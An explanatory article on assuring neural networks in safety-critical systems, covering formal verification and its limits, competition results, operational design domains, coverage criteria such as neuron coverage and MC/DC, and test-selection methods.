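# Test coverage and run-time monitoring for neural networks that cannot be formally verified

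## What formal verification proves and where it stops

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers tuned on examples during training, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers are bringing neural networks into aircraft, cars and medical devices, and they need a reason to trust them before they are used. The strongest reason available is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The specification defines that property and set of inputs precisely.

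For most networks in use, either a proof is infeasible or nobody can write the specification, so engineers turn to testing and run-time monitoring. Testing means running the network on a finite set of inputs, the test suite, and checking the outputs. A coverage criterion lists things the tests should exercise and measures a test suite's thoroughness by the share it has exercised. A run-time monitor checks inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and can raise an alarm. Neither method provides what a proof does, so this section first explains exactly what a proof establishes.

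### Networks and queries

Most verification research deals with feedforward ReLU networks, which consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs y₁, …, yₖ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁y₁ + … + wₖyₖ + b

The neuron then outputs max(0, z). This function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and its output is the neuron's activation for the given input. A neuron is active when z is above zero and inactive otherwise. The last layer usually has no ReLU and returns its sums directly. Training sets the weights and biases, and a verifier treats them as fixed.

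A verification query specifies a set of inputs and a property that the network's output should have for all of them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines the property as g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X, where g is the function the network computes, X is a box of inputs and τ is a threshold. One counterexample, an x in X with g(x) > τ, is enough to show that the property is violated, and anyone can check it by running the network. Proving that the property holds requires an argument that covers infinitely many inputs. A verifier is sound if its answers are never wrong, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

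The field's standard example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which Guy Katz and colleagues used as their case study in *Reluplex* (2017). It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A property to be verified specifies ranges for the inputs and a condition on the scores.

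For image classifiers the usual property is local robustness. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, writes it for a network N and a particular image x₀ as:

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ

In words, changing the image by less than δ does not change the label. This property rules out adversarial examples near x₀, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies them.

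### How a verifier reaches an answer

A toy network shows the machinery. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and six hidden neurons, one for each ordered pair of inputs, computing max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). The output y adds up all six. Since max(0, a) + max(0, −a) is just |a|, the network computes

y = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|

Suppose the query is whether y ≤ 2.5 for all inputs in the cube.

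Bound propagation pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. The simplest form tracks an interval for each neuron. Every difference lies between −1 and 1, so every neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, and y is at most 6. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. A better form replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it, using max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 for an input z between −1 and 1. Each neuron's bound then still depends on z, so bounds can partly cancel when they are added. The two neurons for x₁ and x₂ have opposite z, so their z terms cancel and the pair contributes at most 1. Bounding every pair this way lowers the bound on y to 3, which is still above 2.5.

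Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into cases, typically by whether a particular neuron is active. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, two of the pairs contribute exactly x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃, and their sum, x₁ − x₃, is at most 1. The remaining pair adds at most 1, so y ≤ 2 in this case. There are six such cases, one for each ordering of the inputs, and together they cover the cube, so the property holds. Splitting could not prove y ≤ 1.5, because the input (1, 0, 0) gives y = 2.

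More advanced tools do the same on a larger scale. α,β-CROWN, the strongest of them, uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, tunes the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent and uses each case split to update the bounds, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Several tools also search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, because finding one shows that the property is false.

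### Why the exact problem is hard

A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no split. Each remaining neuron can be active or inactive, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network needed splitting, the limit would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, though most never occur for any input.

Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The claim was correct, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) fixed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The original proof used the counterexample as the solution to check, without showing that a real-valued input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. The difficulty lies in choosing the pattern,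 because once it is fixed, every neuron is a linear function and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

In the other half of the proof, they encode logical formulas as networks to show that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP. The toy network above illustrates a simpler construction, which turns any graph into a network with an input for each node and a pair of opposed neurons for each edge. As Soltanalian notes, the network's largest output over the unit box equals the graph's maximum cut, the most edges that can run between two groups of its nodes. For the toy network, the graph is a triangle, whose maximum cut is 2. Finding maximum cuts is NP-hard, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would also find maximum cuts quickly.

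Verification remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show hardness for one hidden layer and one output, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the matching result for proving that a property holds. Having few inputs helps only up to a point. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that naive enumeration, whose running time has the number of inputs in the exponent, is essentially optimal under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Under another standard assumption, Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network, even after Gaussian noise is added to every weight, so the hard cases do not depend on precisely aligned weights.

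All these theorems concern the worst case. A trained network might be much easier to verify than a network built to encode a graph, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### What the competitions show

The best experiment is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which organisers run every entrant's verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark is a set of related queries whose time limits can total at most six hours, so a single query often gets a minute or two.

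*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the entrants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 regular queries. The July 2026 competition in Lisbon ranked thirteen tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular queries, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92 per cent.

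The 94 per cent flatters the state of the art. Nearly a third of the regular queries come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), and the top two tools solve all of them. The results of α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues, are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
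|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
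| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved every query on it, presumably because some of those queries let only a few pixels vary. Verification time depends on the number of neurons whose state the bounds leave undecided over the input set. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify.

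Some of the competition networks have also been simplified. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and a simpler normalisation step than standard ones. The object detector has a much smaller backbone than the YOLOv2 model it comes from. For a database application that used a tree of networks, the proposers trained a single network instead, because verifiers could not handle switching between networks.

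Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One benchmark uses state-of-the-art networks of this kind for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, one of them classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, certifies 66.0 per cent as both correct and robust to such changes. At 8/255, the figures for the same architecture fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

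Verification can therefore handle much more than toy problems, and a small controller with a few inputs is now a realistic target. The very large networks in many real applications still cannot be verified, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) acknowledge when describing a sister competition in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

### The missing specification

Even with faster verifiers, some tasks would still lack a precise specification to verify a network against. Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, calls a specification actionable when it states what the system must do precisely enough for engineers to deduce what counts as misbehaviour. Collision avoidance has such specifications because people knew how to build collision-avoidance systems before neural networks, but perception does not. Goodloe asks how one would specify a hummingbird, given gigabytes of bird pictures, and there is no good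 answer.

The same goes for "this image contains a pedestrian". A specification would have to determine whether the statement is true for every possible grid of pixel values. Anyone who could write such a specification would have a pedestrian detector and would not need the network. Developers use machine learning for perception because they cannot write one themselves.

Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the network give inputs near x₀ the same label it gives x₀, whether or not that label is correct. A network that labels a pedestrian a lamp post, and keeps doing so under every small change to the input, satisfies the requirement. Goodloe says robustness receives attention partly because it is one of the few actionable specifications available, which is a reason to interpret robustness results cautiously.

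Some researchers include a second network in the specification. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins an image generator, which draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, to a network that estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This is more meaningful than robustness to pixel noise, and the joined network has only five inputs, although the generated images have up to 64 × 64 pixels. But a proof covers only the scenes that the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that these scenes resemble what a camera would see.

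Goodloe recommends concentrating on systems that have actionable specifications and treating the others as basic research. This is sound advice for a regulator, but it excludes perception, where Goodloe finds the most compelling uses of machine learning in autonomous systems.

### What a proof leaves out

Even when a specification exists and the verifier returns "holds", the proof covers only the inputs in the specified set, which can be very small. One benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves, but the example given is a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a set does not include images taken in fog, at dusk or through a scratched lens.

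Formal verification also doesn't cover processing that happens before the network's input. In safeNLP, a large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the query covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The verifier checks a box around the numbers for some known paraphrases, but a new paraphrase may fall outside that box.

When a network controls a machine, what happens after the output matters just as much. Sasaki and colleagues compare tools that verify the whole loop of controller and machine. In one of their benchmarks, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration, and the tools try to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds when the car in front brakes. A proof holds for the benchmark's equations of motion, with their fixed drag coefficient, and for narrow ranges of starting speeds. It does not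 show that a real car on a wet road obeys those equations.

Many proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Their 2026 rules fix one reference environment to make the scoring reproducible, though the organisers concede that the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation. Modelling the actual arithmetic is possible but makes verification harder in theory. For quantised networks, which store their numbers in few bits, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verification is PSPACE-hard, which most theorists believe puts it well beyond NP.

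Verifiers themselves have bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported verdicts for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner. The organisers can catch a false "holds" verdict only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. ACT, which finished tenth, returned "holds" on all 200 vision-transformer queries, while the winner solved 123 of them. ACT's verdicts may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The organisers' long-term remedy is to require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

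### Four kinds of assurance

Even with these conditions, a proof over a set of inputs is the only kind of assurance that rules out every failure in its scope. In practice, most assurance comes from three weaker kinds.

A statistical bound gives an upper limit on how often the network fails, at a stated level of confidence, provided that the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. It allows for rare failures and does not identify the inputs that cause them. The verifier NNV and its successor n2v offer probabilistic guarantees of this kind, calibrated on samples, for networks too large for their exact methods.

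Containment by a fallback limits the damage if the network is wrong. A monitor checks a condition that engineers can specify, and after an alarm the system uses the fallback instead of acting on the network's output. Goodloe's example is a geofence, a boundary that an aircraft must not cross. An autopilot's monitor can check whether the aircraft has crossed the boundary without a specification of good flying, but there is no comparable check for whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat.

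Some evidence makes failure seem less likely without bounding its probability. The VNN-COMP entrant SobolBox produces evidence of this kind. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and returns "holds" if it finds no violation, a verdict its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". It matched the best tools on the 32 queries of one 2026 benchmark, but incurred two penalties for incorrect results on the 21 queries about generated road scenes. Coverage scores are also evidence of this kind. They measure what the tests exercised, and inferring a failure rate from them requires a further argument.

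## Choosing test inputs and deciding what counts as a failure

A tester has to decide which inputs to try and how to tell whether an output is wrong. For ordinary software, the specification helps with both. A perception network has no such specification, so testers start from the system's operational design domain (ODD), a written description of the conditions in which it should work.

### From operating conditions to parameters

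The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. The usual definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. To test against an ODD, engineers turn it into a list of parameters and the range each may take. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters for aircraft into three groups. Environmental parameters include air temperature and, for a camera, brightness and blur. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, describe the aircraft's state. System health parameters specify whether the network must cope with faults such as a failed sensor.

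Their worked example is a component for take-off, whose ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The region is an irregular pentagon, because some combinations of speed and altitude are out of bounds even though each value is acceptable alone. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the network itself to altitudes of zero and above. Tests can then check that the network behaves correctly on the boundary, both at edge cases such as Mach 0.1 at zero feet, where one parameter is at its limit, and at corner cases such as Mach 0.4 at zero feet, where both are.

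The example also shows how an ODD can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and designers who forgot them would find out only in operation. A missing parameter is worse than a wrong range. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie within every listed range but would fall outside the ODD if the list were complete. A coverage score calculated from the listed parameters cannot reveal a missing one. Recorded data can help. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues: how much of the ODD the recorded drives cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the defined scenario categories. Driving that fits none of the categories suggests that the list is incomplete.

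The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole ODD with enough "completeness and representativeness". According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA does not specify how to demonstrate completeness. The paper proposes reducing the number of ODD parameters, identifying which depend on each other, ruling out impossible combinations and dividing each parameter's range into bins. Engineers then check which combinations of bins the test scenarios have reached.

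*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies EASA's two requirements in a loop, using simulated near mid-air collisions. Engineers first compare the dataset's distribution with that of the ODD and add data where there is too little. Once the dataset is representative, they look for missing combinations, add those and start again. The two aims conflict because a representative dataset contains few rare situations, and every rare scenario added to cover a missing combination makes it less representative. Keeping a separate test set for each aim avoids the problem.

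### Counting combinations

Suppose the ODD of a road camera has ten conditions, such as weather, light and road type, with three values each. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many to photograph. Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of values for any few conditions at a time. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of values, so there are 405 pairs of values to cover. For three conditions at a time, there are 120 × 27 = 3,240 triples.

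Each test covers 45 pairs and 120 triples, so covering all the pairs takes at least nine tests, and covering all the triples takes at least 27. Real suites need somewhat more because tests inevitably repeat some combinations.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

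CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in D and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. In the road example, a suite containing 300 of the 405 pairs has 2-way coverage of 74 per cent.

The method comes from ordinary software, where interactions among a few components cause nearly all observed failures. One test per combination may not be enough for a neural network. A program that takes "night" and "rain" as settings will usually treat every rainy night alike, but a network that processes camera images receives a different image each time, so recognising one pedestrian in the rain is weak evidence that it will recognise the next.

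Combinations can still help identify difficult inputs. Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. When the digits were rotated 45 degrees, the classifier correctly identified 49 per cent of the images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training, and 18 per cent of those with at least one new pair.

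The result depended on the choice of factors. Without the autoencoder's map, coverage did not correlate with error, because rotation barely changes the other three factors. If fog makes a network fail but is not on the list of factors, full coverage of the list will not reveal the failure.

### Learning the features from data

For many image tasks, nobody can write a complete list of relevant features. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) to learn the features from the training data. The VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, one for each latent dimension, and its decoder turns such a list back into an image. Training also pushes each dimension towards a standard normal distribution, so it is easy to divide into intervals of equal probability. The method treats each interval as a value of a feature and counts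 combinations of these values.

Their small example uses four test images for a dataset of white shapes on black backgrounds. A filter discards one image, which is entirely black, as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. The VAE has ten latent dimensions, but five are ignored because they hardly vary with the input. Each of the other five is divided into four intervals, which gives 20 intervals to cover individually. The three remaining images cover 11 of them, for a score of 55 per cent. The decoder can then generate two new images that cover the other nine, raising the score to 100 per cent.

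For k useful dimensions with p intervals each, the number of t-way combinations is

C(k, t) × pᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions. The method then subtracts combinations that would hardly ever occur under the normal distribution. A forerunner by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, counts combinations of all the dimensions at once, which Dola and colleagues consider impractical because their own datasets would need up to about 10⁸¹ of them. It works well in two dimensions, however. Byun and colleagues left all 2s and 6s out of a small set of digit tests, and decoding the uncovered cells produced some of the missing digits.

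Dola and colleagues also tested whether the score measures the variety of the inputs and not just their number. On the dataset of shapes, whose true features are known, they compared the effect of adding images with a new feature value against adding about nine times as many images without one. The images with new values raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons.

The score depends on the features the VAE learns. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) notes that developers cannot control which human-understandable feature a dimension learns, if any. The number of useful dimensions also varies between VAEs. Of those that Dola and colleagues trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10, one had 11 useful dimensions and another had 63. With 20 intervals per dimension, the first gives at most 1.3 million triples and the second 318 million, so a coverage percentage means little unless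 the reader knows which VAE was used. A VAE can also lose details that matter. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Dola and colleagues shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels to speed up training, which would erase a distant pedestrian.

Gaps in the training data are a more serious problem for safety. If the training data contain no fog, the VAE is unlikely to learn a dimension for it. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that this kind of coverage includes only in-distribution inputs, so the filter may also reject a foggy test image before it is counted. A suite could score 100 per cent without any foggy images, even if the ODD explicitly includes fog. Input distribution coverage therefore complements an ODD check but cannot replace it.

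### Deciding whether an output is wrong

The oracle is whatever determines whether the output on a test is correct. The most direct oracle is a person who labels the input. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and people make mistakes and disagree about ambiguous images, so some apparent failures are really labelling errors.

For a numerical output, someone also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict steering angles, counting errors at eleven thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees and averaging the counts. That is reasonable for comparing test methods, but a safety engineer has to pick one threshold, and the right one depends on the car's speed and the width of the road.

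Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by using a known relation between a change to the input and its effect on the output. For example, making a photograph slightly darker should not change its label, and mirroring a road scene should reverse the steering angle if the traffic rules don't matter. The tester runs the network on both versions and reports a failure if the outputs break the relation. DeepTest, one of the tools that Dola and colleagues use, transforms images by shifting, rotating, scaling, shearing or blurring them, or by changing their brightness or contrast.

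Each relation holds only within limits. A slightly rotated 6 is still a 6, but at 180 degrees it becomes a 9, and enough blur removes a pedestrian from the image. A network that makes the same mistake on the original and the transformed input passes metamorphic testing, just as it would pass a local robustness check.

Differential testing runs several networks built for the same task on the same input. If two classifiers give different labels and only one label can be right, at least one classifier is wrong. The tester does not need to know which one, so the inputs do not need labels. But networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and the method misses every error they share.

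### DeepXplore's search

DeepXplore, which Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for inputs on which networks disagree. It also tries to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. The search works as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled image and run all the networks on it. If they already disagree, save it. If they agree on a label c, pick one network, j, at random to push away from that label.
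2. Choose a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
3. Score the image x as the sum of Fₖ(x) over all networks k other than j, minus λ₁Fⱼ(x), plus λ₂aₙ(x). Here F is a network's confidence in label c, aₙ is the neuron's activation, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the tester sets.
4. Compute the gradient, which gives the change to each pixel that raises the score fastest. Restrict it to a plausible kind of change, such as making the whole image brighter or darker, covering one rectangle or adding small black patches.
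5. Change the image by a small step in that direction and run the networks again. If they disagree, save the image and record which neurons it activated. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of attempts, and then move on to another image.

Suppose three networks classify an image as a 7 with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the search targets the third. With λ₁ = 1 and leaving out the neuron term, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. Changing the image so that the third confidence falls to 0.4 and the others stay the same raises the score to 1.3. The search keeps making such changes until the third network classifies the image as another digit. The neuron term makes the search less likely to find the same kind of disagreement repeatedly.

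The method needs at least two comparable networks and access to their internals. It also assumes that the changed image still shows a 7. If the black patches cover the part that distinguishes a 7 from a 1, the third network's answer may not be an error.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Software testers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to try to make it crash. Coverage-guided fuzzing for neural networks can work without gradients and with only one network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the usual loop.

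The tool starts with a collection of seed images. It picks one, alters it, for instance by adding noise or shifting it, and runs the network on the altered image. An oracle checks the output, often by testing whether the altered image still gets the seed's label. The tool also checks whether the image exercised anything in the network that earlier tests did not. If it did, the tool adds the image to the collection as a new seed. Otherwise, the tool usually drops the image unless it exposed an error. The tool repeats this process until coverage reaches a target or time runs out.

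Coverage determines which images the tool alters next. The loop is based on the assumption, which researchers dispute, that inputs that exercise new parts of a network are more likely to expose errors.

Because altered images become seeds, small changes can add up. Ten rounds of mild noise may make an image unrecognisable. A well-designed tool therefore limits the distance from the original image, not just from the latest seed.

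### When generated inputs are unrealistic

Dola and colleagues found that most of the images DeepTest produced by changing the brightness of MNIST digits were out-of-distribution (OOD). They also ran three OOD detectors on 2,000 images that DeepTest and DeepXplore had generated from CIFAR-10. The share rejected ranged from 8 to 19 per cent, depending on the detector.

Unrealistic inputs make both failures and coverage scores less informative. A failure on an image that no camera would produce is weak evidence of how the network will fail in use, and the image may not have a correct label. Such images also inflate coverage scores, because they can activate neurons in ways that no realistic input would. A team could therefore reach its coverage target with noise while testing very little of the range of inputs the network will receive on the road.

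Whether an input is relevant depends on the purpose of the test. Byun and colleagues distinguish a network that confuses a mule with a donkey from one that mistakes a donkey for a cat because someone has tampered with the image. They compare this to the difference between functional testing and penetration testing. Failures on tampered images matter if someone might attack the system, but they are poor evidence about ordinary use.

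A generative model can help keep tests realistic. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a VAE to check how probable other tools' test inputs are. CIT4DNN, a tool by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), generates its own tests from combinations of latent features and can target rare ones.

Both approaches judge realism by the training data, which is not the same as the ODD. A VAE trained on summer driving may flag a photograph of a snowstorm as anomalous, but the photograph is a valid and important test if the car has to drive in snow. Testers should therefore reject an input only if it falls outside the ODD or no longer has a clear correct answer, and use an OOD detector to decide which inputs need a closer look.

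### Choosing what to label

Unlabelled images are easy to collect, so testing is often limited by how many of them people can label. Testers can use a test selection metric to rank the unlabelled inputs and pick a few to label. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 such methods, including random selection, on 13 networks that classify digits, film reviews or Android apps, or predict steering angles. They used budgets of 50 to 200 labels.

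They used 30 combinations of network and test set. In 17 of these, the test set was shifted from the training data in one of five ways: corrupted inputs, adversarial examples, data from another source, data from later years, or changed class proportions. Most of these sets were half original and half shifted inputs. Five of the methods work only for classifiers, which leaves 1,640 scenarios across the four budgets.

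The study judged each selection by how well it found errors, estimated the network's accuracy on the whole test set, and improved the network through retraining on the newly labelled inputs. To measure how well a selection found errors, the study counted both wrong predictions and clusters of similar wrong predictions, since many wrong predictions can have the same cause. To check that clusters correspond to causes, Zhang and colleagues retrained digit classifiers on part of one cluster. Accuracy rose by 67 points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 points on the other clusters.

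The results for one classifier of film reviews, with an accuracy of 87 per cent, show how much the goals conflict. The figures are averages over the four budgets, or 125 labels:

| Method | What it selects | Errors found | Clusters of errors | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy after retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any input | 21 | 4.0 | 2.6 | +0.9 |
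| DeepGini | Inputs with uncertain predictions | 69 | 2.0 | 39.9 | +0.4 |
| DSA | Inputs whose activations are unusual for their predicted class | 123 | 2.0 | 82.6 | −2.5 |
| DAT | Uncertain in-distribution inputs and random OOD ones | 35 | 7.5 | 11.8 | +0.6 |

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares an input's activations with those of training examples from the same class and from other classes. It was the best method for finding errors in classifiers, averaging 105 errors per 125 labels, and ranked in the top statistical group in 21 of 22 settings. But nearly all the errors it found in the film reviews fell into two clusters, while random selection found errors in more clusters despite finding only a sixth as many. A team that counts only errors could therefore use all its labels on inputs that expose the same weakness.

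Random selection estimated accuracy best and was off by an average of 2.0 points on classifiers. DSA was off by 73 points, which is unsurprising because it looks for errors. Random selection even beat four methods designed for estimation, the worst of which, DeepEST, was off by 23 points.

This comparison is unfair to DeepEST, which selects inputs that the network is likely to misclassify and then weights the results to correct for that selection. Zhang and colleagues appear to have left out the weights. One digit classifier misclassified 38 of the 125 inputs DeepEST selected, or 30 per cent, when its true error rate was 5 per cent. An unweighted count would therefore be off by about 25 points, and the study reports an estimation error of 26.

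No method was clearly best for retraining. Most gains were small except on adversarial inputs, and the ranking of methods changed with the budget. The rankings for the other two goals were stable across budgets. The kind of shift made little difference overall.

A tester who can label 200 inputs should therefore use some of those labels on a method that searches for errors, ideally one that finds different kinds, and the rest on a random sample that measures accuracy. The tester must exclude the errors found by the search from the accuracy estimate unless they can correct for how the method chose them. A random sample measures accuracy only on the collection it came from, so if that collection contains no night driving, the estimate does not cover night driving.

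## Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise

Structural coverage criteria measure how much of the network's possible internal activity a test suite has produced, much as programmers measure which parts of a program their tests have run. ODD coverage and input distribution coverage describe only the test inputs.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test has executed. A test cannot reveal a bug in a statement it never runs, so tests with low coverage can miss many bugs. Even high coverage doesn't prove a program correct. Full branch coverage also requires the tests to take both routes at every "if".

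Aviation is stricter. DO-178C, the guidance for software on board aircraft, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical functions. A decision is the whole expression that determines which route the program takes, and its conditions are the separate true-or-false parts. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, use the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

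| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision changes, so that condition can change the decision by itself. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 for c ≠ 4. Tests 1 and 2 alone would make every condition and the decision true once and false once, but they would not show which condition changed the decision. A decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations of values, but MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests.

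Code coverage is useless for a neural network because the code has almost no branches. Whatever the input, each layer multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reported that a single random input executed 100 per cent of the code in most of the systems it tested. A good pedestrian detector and a terrible one can run the same lines of code and differ only in their weights. Researchers therefore count something else, usually activations.

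### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage, which DeepXplore's search tries to raise, treats neurons as if they were statements. Write N for the set of neurons, T for the test suite and aₙ(x) for the activation of neuron n on input x. Then

NC(T) = |{n in N : aₙ(x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where the threshold t is zero or a small positive number. Pei and colleagues found that the single input that executed all the code gave a neuron coverage below 10 per cent, so the new measure seemed to leave plenty for further tests to do.

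In practice, a few more tests often bring coverage close to its maximum. Sun and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST digits and found that images of the digit 0 alone gave each of them over 90 per cent neuron coverage. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) report in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that a tenth of the test set was enough to reach the maximum on LeNet-5, another digit classifier.

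In 2018 Lei Ma and colleagues proposed several finer criteria in *DeepGauge*. Three of them use the lowest and highest activations of each neuron n on the training data, written lowₙ and highₙ.

k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σₙ (number of n's sections reached by T) / (k × |N|)

The other two count neurons that leave their training range. Let U be the set of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and L the set that some test pushes below lowₙ. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are

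NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = |U| / |N|

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) needs no training ranges. It compares neurons within a layer:

TKNC(T) = |{n in N : n is among the k most active neurons in its layer for some x in T}| / |N|

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 8 in training, and the tester divides that range into four equal sections. Four tests give activations of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 9. The first two fall in the same section and the third in the next, so the tests reach two of the four sections. The activation of 9 is outside the range, so it doesn't count towards the k-multisection score, but it does count towards boundary and strong-activation coverage.

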